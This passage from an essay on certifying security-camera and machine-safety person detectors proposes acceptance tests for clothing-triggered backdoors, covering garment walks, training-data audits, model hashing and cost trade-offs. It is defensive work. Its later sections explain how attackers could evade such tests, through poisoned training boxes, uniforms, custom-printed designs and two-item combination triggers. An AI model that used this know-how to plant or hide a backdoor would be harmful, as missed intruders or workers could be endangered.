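F = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

A larger α gives more weight to recall. For live alarms in the intruder scenario, α was 0.65. For software that only selected video to record, it was 75, because a false alarm matters less when nobody has to respond at once.

Suppose a system detects 490 of 500 intrusions and raises 10 false alarms. Its recall (r) and precision (p) are both 0.98, so its score is 0.980. If one of the 490 detected intruders had instead worn a trigger and been missed, the score would fall to 0.979. Even if a trigger got into the test footage by chance, it would hardly affect the result. The European Central Bank is much stricter about single errors, and fails a banknote machine that accepts one counterfeit.

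The pass marks for i-LIDS were secret. To apply, a manufacturer needed a score of 0.7 on the public test footage, but the final standard was considerably higher. The best systems received a "Primary" classification. According to a manufacturer's announcement reported in SecurityInformed's *Visual Intelligence Suite Version 10.1 for sterile zone monitoring*, government sites could use such a system as their only means of detecting intruders in high-security applications. A backdoor would be especially dangerous there, since no second sensor would detect an intruder the camera system missed.

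The government stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014 and later withdrew the guide. According to the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide* page, BRE, a British building-research organisation, continued to offer evaluations for the intruder scenario. It is unclear whether a newer public scheme has replaced i-LIDS.

### An acceptance test aimed at triggers

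A better test could keep the private footage and staged intrusions of i-LIDS and add a wide variety of clothing. The design below is a proposal, and no regulator is known to require it.

The supplier hands over the finished model, and the examiner records its hash before buying the garments and objects for the test. The supplier can't know in advance what these items will be and can't alter the model afterwards without changing the hash. The collection should include printed shirts, coats, hats, bags, umbrellas and boxes, plus any uniforms that people wear at the site. An attacker might well choose a uniform, because nobody would question it.

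An actor walks the same route in each test garment and again in plain clothes. If the detector misses the actor both times, the cause is probably the light or the distance. If it misses the actor only in the test garment, the examiner has a reason to test that garment further.

Repeating the walk separates most ordinary errors from a trigger. Suppose a clean detector misses the wearer on 5% of walks, and the examiner tries 200 harmless garments once each. About ten will produce a miss. The examiner then repeats each of those ten walks twice. If the errors are unrelated, a harmless garment has a 0.05³ chance, or 1 in 8,000, of causing three misses in a row, so the chance that any of the 200 will do so is about 2.5%. A trigger that works on 99% of walks would cause three misses in a row 97% of the time. The test takes about 220 walks, plus the comparisons in plain clothes.

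The right definition of a miss depends on how the detector is used. I-LIDS allowed systems ten seconds to raise an alarm, which may be enough for a guard. A forklift truck travelling at 2 metres a second would cover 20 metres in that time, so its detector has to find the person within a fraction of a second.

The examiner should also record the share of frames in which the detector missed the person wearing each garment, even if the alarm eventually went off. A partial effect, like that of one ordinary blue T-shirt in the study by Ma and colleagues, could help the examiner find the real trigger.

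Results should be reported separately for each garment, because an average would hide the one that defeats the detector. The UK's national measurement laboratory set a precedent when it assessed a facial-recognition system for the police and examined how accuracy varied with people's demographic characteristics (NPL, 2026). Clothing would be a new category, but results could be reported in much the same way.

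Edited images let an examiner test many more designs than filming alone. A computer could paste 30,000 designs onto pictures of people and run the images through the detector overnight. The examiner could then have the most suspicious designs printed on real shirts and film people wearing them. Filming is still necessary because a pasted design may fail to set off a backdoor that an attacker planted with photographs of a real garment.

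Model scanning would fit at the same stage. If a scanner recovered a possible trigger, the examiner could print it and add it to the filmed test. The examiner would still need to test the garments after a clean scan, because nobody has shown that scanners reliably find clothing triggers.

Every update needs another test, since one altered update is enough to plant a backdoor. This is stricter than ETSI's recommendation, which covers only major updates and lets the developer decide which ones are major. Repeat tests would take less work than the first because the examiner could run the stored video through the new version. Adding a few new garments each time would gradually widen the search. The stored video would have to stay secret, or an attacker could choose a trigger that doesn't appear in it.

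### Why 200 garments are not enough

This test would probably catch a careless attacker and would find many ordinary blind spots. It would probably not find a well-chosen trigger. Suppose one in every 10,000 designs would set off the backdoor, and the examiner picks designs at random. The chance of trying at least one trigger in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Designs tried | Chance of including a trigger |
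|---|---|
| 200 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

With 200 designs, the examiner would miss the trigger 98% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence that a detector had no such backdoor. If 1 detector in 1,000 had one before the test, about 0.98 in 1,000 of those that passed would still have one.

Testing 30,000 designs on film, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. Even this estimate assumes that every trigger works whenever it is in view. An attacker can make the search harder by using a trigger that works only when two items appear together. For example, 100 hats and 100 shirts make 10,000 possible outfits, and only one of them might hide its wearer from the detector.

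The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If a backdoor also reacted slightly to similar garments, so that 20 designs in 10,000 gave some sign of it, 200 attempts would include at least one of them about 33% of the time. But an attacker could print a new design that no shop sells, and random purchases would then never find it.

Examining how the model was made can give a much better chance of finding a backdoor for the same effort. If 3% of the training images had missing boxes, as in the T-shirt experiments, an examiner who checked 200 random images instead of 200 garments would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one altered image. The examiner wouldn't have to guess the trigger, because the image would show a person without a box.

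If only 0.1% of the images are altered, the chance of detecting the tampering falls to 18%, and checking labels can't reveal every kind of tampering. A certificate therefore has to cover the model's whole production, including who labelled the images, which software trained the model and who could change the trained model. Signed provenance records would let the examiner check much of this.

The certificate should also include the hash of the approved model, so that inspectors could check installed cameras in the way proposed for banknote machines. Any other version of the model would need its own approval.

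### The objections of cost and secrecy

Suppliers can reasonably object that all this is expensive. The European Parliament and Council say that complying with the AI Act as a whole has been more burdensome than expected, and the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system. Testing for backdoors would add to that burden, and no criminal is known to have used a clothing trigger against a working security camera.

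The cost of testing per camera depends mainly on how many cameras the supplier sells. If a full examination cost €60,000, a supplier that sold 10,000 cameras would pay €6 for each, while one that sold 300 would pay €200 for each. That could drive the smaller supplier out of the market. Several suppliers could share a laboratory, its actors and its collection of garments. Regulators could also require the full examination only where a missed person could cause serious harm, such as at a power station or in front of a moving machine. A shop with a night guard could manage with a short test and a basic record of how the model was made.

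The filmed test would be useful even without attackers, because it would reveal blind spots that a forklift manufacturer would want to find, such as a failure to detect people behind large boxes. Searching through tens of thousands of random designs is much harder to justify, because it would cost a great deal and still leave the attacker with a good chance of success.

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. A supplier may have spent years collecting its images, and a competitor could learn a lot from them or from the model's weights. Pictures of identifiable people can also raise privacy problems. The supplier therefore has good reasons not to send everything to an outside laboratory.

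The examiner can check the images and the model without taking copies away. A supplier with 100,000 labelled images could give the examiner a list of hashes, each computed from one image and its boxes. The examiner would then choose 500 entries at random and look at those images on the supplier's premises. The supplier would reveal only 0.5% of the collection, and could not correct the boxes in a chosen image without changing its hash. The examiner could also scan the model there, on a computer with no network connection, so that the weights never left the building.

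A dishonest supplier could still prepare a clean collection for the examiner and train the model on another. To make this harder, the examiner could watch the start of a training run and check the hashes of the images it uses against the list. For a critical site, the buyer might want someone to supervise the whole run. This would be expensive and intrusive, and if a supplier refused, as some would, the buyer would have to choose another or rely more on sensors that don't use the same model.

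The laboratory also has to keep its garments secret, but a supplier whose detector failed on one could fairly complain that it couldn't challenge the result. The laboratory could show that supplier the garment and the footage, let it repeat the walk, and then replace the garment before testing anyone else's detector.
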